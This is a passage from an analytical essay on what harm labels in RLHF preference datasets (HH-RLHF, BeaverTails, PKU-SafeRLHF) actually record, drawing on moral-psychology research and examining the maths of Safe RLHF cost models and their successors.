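Strength of opinion does not explain the gap between ethics and taste. The students in the first experiment mostly agreed that Sinatra was the better singer, with an average rating of 4.87, but only 3% called the statement true. However, when Goodwin and Darley controlled for strength of agreement, the gap between ethics and convention was no longer statistically significant in the first experiment, though it remained significant in the second.

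*Moral objectivism across the lifespan* reports a similar contrast in two studies from 2016. Participants treated ethical statements as almost as objective as statements of physical fact, and significantly more objective than statements of taste. Younger participants treated ethical statements as less objective than older participants did.

The averages hide large differences between moral issues. In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, 61% of students called the statement about bank robbery true, but only 2% called the statement that abortion is permissible true, even though the students tended to agree with it. Only 13 of the 50 students put all eight ethical statements in the same category. Moss and colleagues (2025) describe later research suggesting that people commonly treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative.

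Students may have been reluctant to call a view on abortion true because they knew how many people disagree about it. Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley later found that people rate a moral claim as more objective when they think others share it, and rate condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise for good acts. A rater who knows that couples have different ideas about privacy might therefore say that people can disagree about answer B without anyone being mistaken, even if her own objection to it is moral.

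Conventions cause the opposite problem. In the first experiment, 86% of students said that a statement about driving on the left was true, a higher share than for a statement about bank robbery. The researchers had told them to assume that everything happened in the United States, where anyone can look up the traffic rules. People can evidently think that a question has a correct answer without thinking that it is a moral question. If a rater says that someone who disagrees about B must be mistaken, this is good evidence that she isn't just reporting a taste, but she may be predicting that the partner will suffer rather than making a moral judgment.

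Goodwin and Darley also had to check that the disagreements were real. One student suggested that the other person had imagined police officers shooting at a criminal, while he had imagined terrorists firing on a crowd. The researchers excluded seven of 102 responses for reasons like this. Raters could easily misunderstand each other in the same way, since one may picture a jealous boyfriend and another someone who fears for a partner's safety.

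### Asking people whether their view is moral

Turiel's questions depend on a prior view of what a moral judgment looks like. In 2005, Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis asked people more directly how far their feelings about an issue were connected to their core moral beliefs or convictions. Later versions of the questionnaire add items about moral principles and fundamental questions of right and wrong, and people answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

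*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), a review of this research, divides attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral convictions. People can hold different kinds of attitudes about the same issue. One person supports legal abortion because she wants protection against an unwanted pregnancy, another takes the position of her church, and a third thinks the opposing view is morally wrong. A researcher who classified abortion as a moral issue beforehand would misdescribe the first two people's attitudes.

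Moral conviction is also different from attitude strength, which psychologists measure by asking how important, certain or central an attitude is to the person. A music lover can be certain that one recording is better than another, and care a great deal about it, without considering it a moral matter. Skitka and colleagues report that attitude strength and moral conviction sometimes predict opposite results.

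They also report a combined analysis of three studies covering 21 issues, in which moral conviction had a correlation of 0.50 with how objectively true people thought their position was (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). This is substantial, but differences in conviction account for only about a quarter of the differences in perceived objectivity, so the two measures overlap but are not interchangeable.

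Studies in the United States and China have also found that people with strong moral conviction about an issue want more social distance from those who disagree with them. In experiments, they sat farther from someone they believed held the opposite view. People are usually much more tolerant of differences in taste, as Blackburn's staircase would suggest.

Authorities have less influence over moral attitudes. After the US Supreme Court upheld the states' power to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide, researchers asked people whether they thought the decision was fair and whether they accepted it. The strength of people's moral conviction about the issue predicted their answers better than their earlier opinion of the Court did. In an experiment by Mullen and Nadler (2008), people read about a legal decision and received a pen to fill in a questionnaire. They were more likely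 to steal the pen if the decision went against their moral convictions.

These findings suggest that raters with strong moral views will sometimes resist a developer's guidelines. If the guidelines permit answers like B, a rater who thinks such answers are deeply wrong may keep marking them as harmful. The developer would see poor compliance, although the rater's labels would be among those in the dataset most likely to be moral judgments.

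The research is limited as evidence about raters. It relies on people's reports of their own attitudes, and the review was written by researchers who helped develop the approach. Most of the issues studied were public controversies, such as abortion and gun control, on which many people already have firm views. A rater working through a long list of comparisons may feel no such conviction about most of them. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that moral attitudes are generally more stable over time than other attitudes, but that the effect varies by topic.

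### Disgust, manners and offensive words

Disgust can make people treat a breach of manners almost as they treat a moral wrong. Kelly and colleagues describe experiments by Shaun Nichols in which American children judged disgusting breaches of etiquette to be serious, wrong regardless of what an authority said, and wrong everywhere. College students agreed, except that they did not extend the rule to other places. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues found that poorer groups in Brazil and the United States considered it a serious moral wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag, even in private.

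Nichols proposed that negative emotion produces most of the features of a moral response. Kelly and colleagues tested this with funeral rituals in which people eat parts of their dead relatives. Of their participants, 74% said the practice was OK in foreign cultures, but only 56% said so when the group lived in Northern California. If the practice disgusted them, as the researchers assumed, disgust did not make them judge it by the same standard everywhere.

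Some apparent disgust may be a judgment about harm. Royzman (2011) cites earlier experiments with colleagues on spitting at a dinner table and incest between siblings, which psychologists had used as examples of harmless offences. Beliefs about harm, broadly understood, were a better predictor than negative emotion of whether people moralised these acts. A rater who marks a revolting answer as more harmful may therefore believe that it harms someone, even if the researcher sees no victim.

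Beliefs about harm do not reliably turn an attitude into a moral conviction, though. In *Attitude moralization*, Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt concluded from two experiments and a field study that moralization probably does not depend on perceptions of harm. Moral convictions can also affect beliefs about harm. In a presidential election study that Skitka and colleagues describe in their review, people with stronger moral convictions about the candidates early on later expected more harm if the candidate they opposed won. If raters behave similarly, a rater's factual belief about harm may result from a moral attitude.

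Offensive language is especially hard to classify. Convention largely determines which words and forms of address are rude, and Goodwin and Darley classed a statement about first names as a convention. Yet the children Nisan (1987) studied in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the responses that mark a moral judgment, even about calling a teacher by his first name. Askell and colleagues included offensiveness in their definition of harm, so raters have to judge such cases.

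A rater who objects to an answer full of swear words may simply dislike them, or she may be enforcing a rule of politeness. If the user is a novelist who wants realistic dialogue for a foul-mouthed character, the rule no longer seems to apply, and an objection based on it should disappear. An objection to a racial slur might remain if the rater thinks the answer demeans people other than the user.

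### Questions to ask after a harm label

A developer could adapt these tests for a sample of raters. Suppose a rater has marked answer B as more harmful than answer A. Her responses to the questions below would depend on why she made that judgment.

| Question | Informative answer | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Would it still be worse for the assistant to give B if the guidelines permitted it? | "Yes" counts against the application of an instruction | A liking, a moral attitude or a factual belief |
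| Another rater thinks A is more harmful. Must one of you be mistaken? | "Yes" counts against a liking | A moral attitude, a factual belief or a different reading of the guidelines |
| If you both expected the same consequences, would you still disagree? | "Yes" counts against a purely factual belief | A liking, a moral attitude or a different reading of the guidelines |
| Would B still be worse if its tone and style were as good as A's? | "Yes" counts against a liking for the way A reads | A moral attitude, a factual belief or an instruction |
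| How far is your choice connected to your core moral beliefs? | A high rating supports a moral attitude | A rater who wants to appear principled |

The permission question has to ask what is worse for the assistant to do, rather than what is more harmful. New guidelines would not affect how much the partner suffers, so a rater who was only predicting suffering would have no reason to change her answer about harm. Kelly and colleagues likewise asked whether the act was OK. Since the order of their scenarios influenced the answers, half the raters should consider the permitted case first and half the prohibited case.

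These questions are less useful for detecting a non-attitude, so the researcher would also have to show the rater the same pair again later. She should also record how certain the rater is, so that strong opinions aren't mistaken for moral ones. She should ask all these questions after the rater has labeled the pair, because mentioning morality beforehand might change the choice.

The most useful comparison would be with helpfulness labels. The developer could ask the same raters how closely their choice of the more helpful answer in the same pairs was connected to their moral beliefs, and whether they would still disagree with another rater who expected the same consequences. If harm labels record moral attitudes, raters should report more moral conviction about them than about helpfulness labels they are equally sure of. Similar ratings for both would suggest that the harm question had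 not isolated the moral part of the judgment.

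## What raters were told to judge

Asking raters follow-up questions like these would be the most direct way to find out what a harm label records, but developers have already published the instructions they gave raters. These don't show why a rater made a particular choice, but they do show how much of the judgment the developer left to her.

### The better answer and the worse one

Anthropic's public HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset combines conversations from two separate tasks, helpfulness and red-teaming. Each conversation continued from the answer the worker picked. Conversations therefore tended to improve in the helpfulness task, where workers picked the better answer, and to deteriorate in red-teaming, where they picked the worse one.

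The basic red-teaming instructions had the heading "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things" and gave workers the goal of getting the model to be obnoxious, offensive and harmful. A worker might therefore choose an answer as "more harmful" because it was worse, or because it would make the next provocation easier. Bai and colleagues set the task up this way so that workers could fully trick and exploit the model. They came to think this design was a poor way to teach good behaviour, and advised other developers to have raters choose the more beneficial answer. In a red-teaming pair, the answer that counts as harmless is only the less bad of the two, and a worker who disapproved of both could not record that.

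The main dataset has about 96,000 helpfulness labels and 44,000 harm labels. All but about 2,000 of the harm labels compare answers from the first model the researchers deployed.

For the most part, Anthropic let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method, not to define the words. They thought human feedback was most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They also hoped that varied data from a crowd would be as useful as a smaller, intensively checked set. They chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. When they began this selection, though, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

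The workers' freedom also had limits. In longer instructions for the helpfulness task, the researchers wrote that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A worker who asked for help reading her partner's messages could follow this advice and mark answer A, the refusal, as more *helpful*, which would put her moral objection to snooping in the helpfulness data.

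In a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, the researchers also suggested that workers ask for important information and treat factual errors in the reply, or at least confident ones, as harmful. A wrong train time could then count as harm if the journey mattered enough, though few people would call it immoral. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with these workers as they came up. But the Slack channel was for a select group, while a second group of workers received mainly red-teaming tasks, so many harm labels probably rest on the short basic instructions alone.

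Workers indicated how strongly they preferred an answer, and Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison with the weakest rating. This would remove some non-attitudes, or choices by workers who had no view, though an indifferent worker could just as easily choose a stronger rating.

### A checklist before the ranking

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave raters far less freedom. They took opening questions from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and another collection of prompts, and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write several answers to each. The raters did not talk to the model and judged the same answers for both helpfulness and harm.

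In the first stage, a rater reads one question with one answer and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drug abuse, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexually explicit and adult content
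- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, laws and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

Raters label a question-answer pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. Because they judge the question and answer together, a pair with a harmful question can still be safe if the reply is good.

In the second stage, a rater sees several answers to one question, each with its safety label, and ranks the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. The larger version of the dataset has about 334,000 safety labels and 362,000 comparisons of each kind. Dai and colleagues used the same two stages for Safe RLHF.

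Ji and colleagues required raters to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one for harmlessness, and their guide calls any other order a logical error. In the example of the request for a partner's messages, answer B gives the instructions, so it is unsafe under the privacy category, which covers unauthorised access to personal data. Answer A, which suggests a conversation, is safe and must therefore rank above B. A rater who thinks a safety label is wrong can flag it for the research team to check. But she can't accept that B violates privacy and still rank it above A because she thinks the user's fears justify looking at the messages.

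In a mixed pair, then, the harm label follows from the category check and adds nothing to it. Raters gave the label "safe" in about 45% of cases and "unsafe" in about 55%. If the labels of two answers to the same question were unrelated, the share of mixed pairs would be

$$2 \times 0.446 \times 0.554 \approx 0.49$$

or about half. The true share is probably lower, since a dangerous question tends to draw dangerous answers, but the rule must still settle a large part of the data.

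Under the rule, a violation in any single category also outweighs everything else. Suppose a user in distress gets one answer that swears at length but warmly urges him to call a friend, and another that politely declines to discuss the matter. If the rater counts the swearing as foul language, she has to label the warm answer unsafe and rank it second. She may think the polite answer abandons him, but she can't record that in the harm label.

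When both answers are safe, the guide tells raters to prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance and less legal risk. It treats a bare refusal as safe, but an answer that adds advice, facts and moral guidance as safer. In these pairs, "less harmful" comes close to meaning "more responsible and better informed". The guide probably leaves most to a rater's own sense of harm when both answers are unsafe and she has to decide, for example, which of two robbery plans is worse.

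### Harms of doubtful moral standing

Some of the categories describe things almost everyone would condemn, such as child abuse and terrorism. Others cover things many people would not consider moral issues. Under "sexually explicit and adult content", an answer counts as unsafe if the assistant agrees to a user's request to talk dirty, even though nobody else is involved. The guide's examples of "non-violent unethical behaviour", a moral category by name, include pranks and teaching people to swear as well as bullying and plagiarism.

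Under the category of controversial topics, an answer can count as harmful for expressing a moral conviction. An answer on such a topic is safe if it stays neutral and presents both sides, and unsafe if it gives a strong subjective opinion. Eating dog meat is one of the guide's examples, so a rater who believes that eating dogs is cruel should mark an answer unsafe if it firmly agrees with her. Ji and colleagues exempt some moral questions whose answers they consider beyond dispute, such as whether Hitler was a bad person, so raters have to know which questions the researchers would exempt.

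Politics also affects the list. The guide's examples under violence and incitement include encouraging users to take part in demonstrations. Many people think joining a peaceful demonstration harms nobody, and some consider it a duty. A rater who marks such encouragement as unsafe may be applying the rule without sharing the attitude behind it.

Factual accuracy matters only when an error bears on personal safety, law or morality. In one of the guide's examples, a user asks what happened on January 6th and the answer describes a Ukrainian election, which is wrong but safe. An answer that says drink-driving is illegal, then tells the user to drive slowly when doing it, is unsafe.

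For the helpfulness ranking in BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues told raters to set law and morality aside and consider only whether the answer gets "the job done". Under this rule, the more detailed and workable of two plans for a crime is more helpful. This separates helpfulness from harmlessness much more strictly than Anthropic did, since its longer instructions included refusing some requests as part of being helpful. The same polite refusal could therefore win on helpfulness under Anthropic's instructions and lose under BeaverTails'.

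### Why the researchers wrote a checklist

For the first two weeks, Ji and colleagues had raters judge safety and rank the answers in a single step. The researchers and raters disagreed about what makes an answer to a harmful question harmless, particularly whether a wrong answer is harmful and how an assistant should discuss marijuana legalisation or gun control. These disagreements made much of the ranking data unusable. The researchers concluded that their criteria had been too simple and broke them down into yes-or-no questions. Agreement in their quality checks then rose by about 15%.

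They also selected raters for agreement. Candidates had to match at least 90% of the research team's answers on a test, and about 70 of roughly 200 remained. A contractor's inspectors reviewed each batch of labels. The researchers then sampled the batch again and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. In the first two weeks, the researchers rejected every batch.

These measures are sensible if the aim is to apply one standard consistently. But some of the early disagreements, such as those over gun control, may well have been moral, and the checklist could work without resolving them. A rater could keep her opinion about guns and still learn that the safe answer presents both sides. Her later agreement with the researchers would show that she understood their rule, not that she shared their view.

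### More categories, severity levels and a machine's advice

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a successor to BeaverTails, with about 265,000 safety-labelled question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 comparisons. Its list of harms grew to 19 categories and resembles a criminal code more than a list of moral wrongs. "Controversial topics" and "non-violent unethical behaviour" are no longer separate categories, and the new ones include copyright, national security, public order, environmental damage and white-collar crime.

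Raters also give each unsafe answer one of three severity levels:

| Level | Typical impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort to individuals or a limited effect on society, with no breach of the law | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death, and possibly a breach of the law | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Very serious consequences for whole groups | National or international resources |

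On this scale, a workable plan to murder one person would normally count as moderate, even though murder is gravely wrong. The levels measure how far the damage spreads and who has to deal with it, so raters need beliefs about consequences and sometimes about the law. Answer B might be minor where reading a partner's messages is legal and moderate where it is a crime. Ji and colleagues ask raters to consider what might follow from an answer without extrapolating too far. This is a milder form of the speculation that led Ouyang and colleagues to drop their general question about harm.

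OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first produced a recommended label and an analysis, and the raters then refined their judgments with its help. Ji and colleagues did this because raters' labels had remained inconsistent even after extensive training. It may improve consistency, but it also makes it easy for a tired rater to answer without forming a view.

GPT-4 also used shorter definitions than those in the paper's main list of harms. The list defines "sexual content" as illegal pornography and sexual acts without consent, while GPT-4's prompt defines it as inappropriate or explicit sexual material, which would include a sexual story about two consenting adults. A rater who accepted the recommended label for such a story would follow the broader definition, perhaps without noticing.

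The PKU-SafeRLHF instructions are the clearest attempt in these datasets to keep personal taste out of the ratings. Raters should treat a comparison as unmarkable if it rests solely on personal preference, as it may with two pieces of creative writing. This would exclude cases where the rater knows she is choosing by taste, but it can't exclude cases where she mistakes a dislike, such as revulsion at a crude but harmless joke, for a judgment about harm.

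The helpfulness question changed as well. BeaverTails raters ignored correctness, whereas PKU-SafeRLHF puts accuracy first. In one published PKU-SafeRLHF example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Raters judged an answer that warns against bribery and recommends a lawyer to be both more harmless and more helpful than one that explains how to pay through an intermediary. Under the BeaverTails guide, raters would probably have judged the bribery instructions more helpful. Pooling the helpfulness labels from the two datasets therefore combines answers to different questions.

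Ji and colleagues also collected a third label, a single overall preference that combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which helps distinguish the five readings. If raters have moral attitudes about harm, their overall preference should often match the harm label when the other two labels conflict, because moral considerations tend to override others. If they merely dislike the more harmful answer, they should be more willing to choose it when it is much more useful. This comparison would be informative only if raters had not already been instructed in the guidelines which consideration comes first.

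Meta collected separate safety and helpfulness comparisons for Llama 2. As with the other datasets, separating the two does not by itself show whether a safety comparison reflects the rater's own objection or her reading of the guidelines.

### What each design favours

| | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the worse answer while trying to provoke the model | Rank answers that already have safety labels | Compare two answers that already have safety labels, with severity levels and advice from GPT-4 |
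| Who defines harm | Mostly the rater | The researchers, in 14 categories | The researchers, in 19 categories and three levels |
| Where the rater's own view has most room | Throughout | Pairs of unsafe answers | Pairs of unsafe answers at the same level |
| Readings the design favours | A liking or a moral attitude | The application of an instruction | The application of an instruction, often with a factual belief about harm |

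Anthropic's workers could follow their consciences, but the basic instructions didn't stop them from marking an answer as more harmful because it was ruder or uglier. The words "obnoxious" and "offensive" even encourage such judgments. Raters for the two Peking University datasets had less room to follow either their consciences or their tastes.

These are tendencies of the designs, not findings about the raters. An Anthropic worker may have made up their own checklist, and a BeaverTails rater may have cared deeply about every category she ticked.

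### The case against leaving "harmless" undefined

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, criticise Anthropic for a "hands-off approach" to ethical questions. They argue that without clear guidelines or an ethical framework, raters will interpret those terms inconsistently and ethical standards may suffer. They cite experiments by Wu and Aji in which raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. If style can outweigh truth in raters' judgments, it could plausibly outweigh harm too, but that would need to be tested separately.

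The critics also quote Askell and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who proposed the criteria, who warned that the criteria are at least somewhat subjective and that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. The critics think that leaving the definition to crowdworkers conflicts with that advice.

Another objection is that comparing answers tolerates harm as long as the alternative is worse. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make this objection to a later Anthropic method, in which a language model chooses the less harmful of two answers, but it applies equally to the red-teaming data. It is less of a problem for BeaverTails, where both answers can be labelled unsafe and the higher-ranked one keeps that label. Choosing the less harmful answer also doesn't commit a rater to approving of it. The objection is strongest against a developer who treats the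 chosen answer as harmless.

Another of their criticisms applies to both free interpretation and checklists. Raters judge isolated examples, but many harms depend on how people and institutions use a system. For example, telling one user how to read a partner's messages may hurt one person, but an assistant that told everyone who asked might change how much privacy couples can expect. A rater comparing two answers has little reason to consider that wider effect.

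Ji and colleagues at Peking University wrote clear guidelines, which would answer the complaint about inconsistency. But a more exact definition leaves less room for the rater's own moral attitude. Ji and colleagues made moral judgments when they decided which questions were beyond dispute, and raters who followed the guide passed those judgments on. A label can therefore express the moral attitude of whoever wrote the instructions rather than the rater's. A developer who trains on such labels can more easily say whose standard the model reflects than Anthropic can, but has less reason to call that standard the raters' moral sense.

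For most answers, we can't tell whether a rater followed the checklist or her conscience, because she would condemn advice on hurting a child, for example, with or without a checklist. A better test is an answer on which the two probably differ, such as one that condemns eating dogs or encourages a peaceful march. A researcher could ask the same raters, outside the labeling task, whether an assistant would be wrong to give these answers. If many of them said no after marking the answers as unsafe, the labels would reflect the checklist rather than the raters' own moral views.

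## What a cost model adds to a second preference score

Raters following the BeaverTails checklist could record that an answer was unacceptable, while Anthropic's workers could record only that it was worse than the one beside it. Dai and colleagues used these safety labels and the harm labels to train a cost model, which gives unsafe answers a positive score and safe ones a negative one. They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its costs below a limit. Many moral rules seem to work like this, since people often think that being useful to one person doesn't justify wronging another.

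### Why comparisons have no zero

Suppose a developer has only harm labels and fits scores to them with the Bradley–Terry formula, as for helpfulness. In the request about a partner's messages, let *C*(A) be the harm score of the refusal and *C*(B) the harm score of the instructions. The predicted probability that a rater marks B as more harmful depends only on the difference between them, so adding any number *k* to both scores changes nothing:

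$$\sigma\big((C(B)+k)-(C(A)+k)\big)=\sigma\big(C(B)-C(A)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Scores of −1 and 1 fit the label exactly as well as scores of 99 and 101. Similarly, a hiker who knows only that one hut is 200 metres higher than another can't tell whether either is above the tree line.

More comparisons don't help. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so *k* can differ between prompts without affecting the fit. Using one network to score all the prompts probably keeps the scores roughly comparable, but the labels don't show how answer B compares with a careless chicken recipe written for a different prompt.

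Starting in their second round of training, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty for large scores. Its only purpose is to make training more stable by keeping the scores near zero, and it would do the same whatever the raters had compared.

Harm labels alone can support the claim that B is worse than A, but not that B is wrong, because a rater who compares two robbery plans leaves the same kind of record as one who compares two harmless jokes.

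### The imagined borderline answer

The cost model gets its zero from the safety labels. For one pair, let *w* be the answer the rater marked as more harmful and *l* the other one. Let *s* be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Leaving out the penalty for large scores, the loss that training tries to minimise is

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(C(w)-C(l)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_w\,C(w)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_l\,C(l)\big)$$

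The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two penalise the model for scoring an answer on the wrong side of zero.

Dai and colleagues show that these extra terms are comparisons too. They imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, without specifying its content, and give it a cost of zero. Calling a real answer with cost *C* unsafe then amounts to judging it more harmful than the borderline one, which has probability σ(*C* − 0) = σ(*C*). Calling it safe amounts to the opposite judgment, which has probability σ(−*C*).

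In the messages example, a rater labels A safe and B unsafe, and marks B as more harmful. The table shows the loss for three sets of costs, all with the same difference in cost between A and B.

| Cost of A | Cost of B | Loss from the comparison | Loss from A's safety label | Loss from B's safety label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
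| −3 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.49 |

All three rows fit the comparison equally well, but the middle row, where zero falls between the two answers' scores, best fits the safety labels. If the rater had called both answers unsafe, the top row's loss would drop to 0.49 and the middle row's would rise to 1.75.

The formula also converts a cost into the probability that a rater will call the answer unsafe. A cost of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a cost of 5 to a chance above 99%. The score therefore partly measures how predictable the verdict is. An answer that breaks a minor rule in an obvious way could have a high cost even if it would do little harm.

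The first cost model matched 95.6% of the safety labels in its test data but only 74.5% of the harm comparisons. On data pooled from all three rounds, a later model matched 85.8% and 70.4%. The safety labels were thus easier to predict than the harm rankings. One would expect this if raters were applying a checklist, but a verdict on one plainly dangerous answer may also just be easier to predict than a choice between two answers.

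### From every answer to the average

Dai and colleagues first state their aim as a limit on every answer. The language model should have the highest average helpfulness score *R* that it can reach, on condition that

$$C(x,y)\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y \text{ the model gives}$$

This is a prohibition. If B has a positive cost, the model may not give it, however helpful it is. But a language model can write an enormous number of answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that all of them are safe. The researchers therefore replaced the condition with one about the average:

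$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$$

The developer chooses *d*. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so in those later rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

To enforce the limit, the researchers used a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a problem with a limit into one without. The multiplier, λ, sets how heavily cost counts against helpfulness at a given moment. Training favours answers with a high value of *R* − λ*C*, and λ itself changes as training goes on:

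$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C]+d\big)$$

λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. α controls how fast λ changes. In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01, so an average cost of 5 would raise λ to about 1.05, and an average of −5 would lower it to about 0.95.

Suppose answer B, which gives the instructions, has a helpfulness score of 2 and a cost of 1, while answer A, the refusal, scores −1 on both. The combined score, helpfulness minus λ times cost, is 2 − λ for B and λ − 1 for A. Training favours the instructions when λ is below 1.5 and the refusal when it is above.

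In this form, λ penalizes B without forbidding it, and the size of the penalty depends on how the model answers everyone else. If the other answers become very safe, the average drops below the limit, λ falls, and the instructions for reading the messages may again have the higher combined score, although the partner's situation hasn't changed. Some car emissions rules similarly let a manufacturer sell a high-emission model if the average across its fleet is low enough. People who think it wrong to read a partner's messages don't usually think that nine considerate answers entitle the assistant to help someone do it in the tenth.

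Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two answers, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. A rater would almost certainly call an answer safe at either −5 or −10, so a little extra certainty that a recipe is harmless can offset an answer that nearly every rater would call unsafe.

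The average cost also depends on how far apart the cost model spaces the answers, and the labels determine that spacing only loosely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that two sets of costs can rank every case identically and still have different averages. Three answers with costs of −2, −1 and 1 average about −0.7, which meets a limit of zero. If the last cost is 10 instead, the order and the safety labels stay the same, but the average is about 2.3, which exceeds the limit.

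Li and colleagues argue that real costs often include a few very large ones, as when a robot hits one obstacle and then goes on to hit others, and that the usual models underestimate them. To correct for this, they push the costs of unsafe cases some distance above zero in training. But a yes-or-no label doesn't record how unsafe an answer is, so the researchers have to choose how far to push.

Choosing a larger *d* helps in practice, and harmful answers became much rarer after Safe RLHF training. But because costs have no lower limit, safe enough answers can offset a harmful one in the average, whatever the value of *d*.

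### A moving price against a fixed one

Dai and colleagues tested whether the moving multiplier improved on reward shaping, a simpler method that multiplies the cost by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the helpfulness score. They tried seven weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided these extremes, but the models still improved less than with Safe RLHF.

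The zero point matters only for the moving multiplier. With a fixed weight, adding a constant to every cost changes all the combined scores equally, so training favours the same answers. The experiment therefore suggests that having a zero point makes it easier to find a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. It doesn't show that the model treats harm as forbidden, because it compares two ways of weighting a penalty for harm.

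In another test, the researchers used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost. Such a classifier has a threshold between safe and unsafe, but it isn't trained on harm comparisons. Training with it was much less effective at making the model harmless, so the comparisons must contain useful information that the safety labels lack.

Most of that information probably comes from pairs where both answers have the same safety label, since the checklist already determined the order in mixed pairs. The test doesn't separate pairs of unsafe answers from pairs of safe ones, so the improvement could reflect the raters' moral judgment, the guide's idea of a responsible answer, or both.

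### Limits on each answer

Peng and colleagues tried to restore the limit on every answer. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), treats the negative costs of safe answers as zero, so the two answers with costs of −10 and 5 average 2.5 instead of −2.5. Training considers only helpfulness for safe answers. For unsafe ones, it also applies a penalty, which can grow but never shrink.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models, using a published cost model and then GPT-4 to judge the answers.

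| Starting model | Training | Change in average helpfulness score | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

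The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.5 even though more than 9% of its answers had a positive cost, because answers with negative costs offset them. GPT-4 judged a different mix of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable, but RePO did better in both.

RePO still does not strictly prohibit harmful answers. Peng and colleagues prove that their formula matches the limit on every answer if the penalty can grow indefinitely. In practice they cap the penalty to keep training under control, and with any cap, a harmful answer can score higher than a harmless one if it is helpful enough.

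Another reply is to keep the average but require more certainty about it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost, which adds a margin that depends on how widely the costs vary. They then test the model on held-out prompts. If they can't be confident enough that the true average is within the limit, the procedure returns no model.

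In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the new method never returned a model that broke the limit. In a separate experiment with one trial per limit, ordinary Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. GPT-4 judged the new method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

But a model can pass the final test and still give many harmful answers. Suppose its costs on 4,000 held-out prompts average −0.5, with a standard deviation of 10. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average is about −0.3, so the model passes. If the costs follow a bell curve, 48% of the answers have costs above zero. The guarantee also holds only if people keep asking the same kinds of questions after release.

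Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, because they think the safety-label terms artificially stretch the scores, but they still treat costs above zero as harmful. Without the safety labels, nothing in the data sets zero at the point where raters would separate harmful responses from harmless ones, so the method gives high confidence about a limit whose meaning is unclear.

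Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of a model's costs with that of the model it started from. They rank each model's answers from least to most harmful and require the new model's cost to be lower at each position. This suits comparison data, which don't set a zero point for cost, because adding a constant to every cost shifts both models' costs equally. However, a model could meet this requirement by being less harmful than the old one and still be plainly unsafe.

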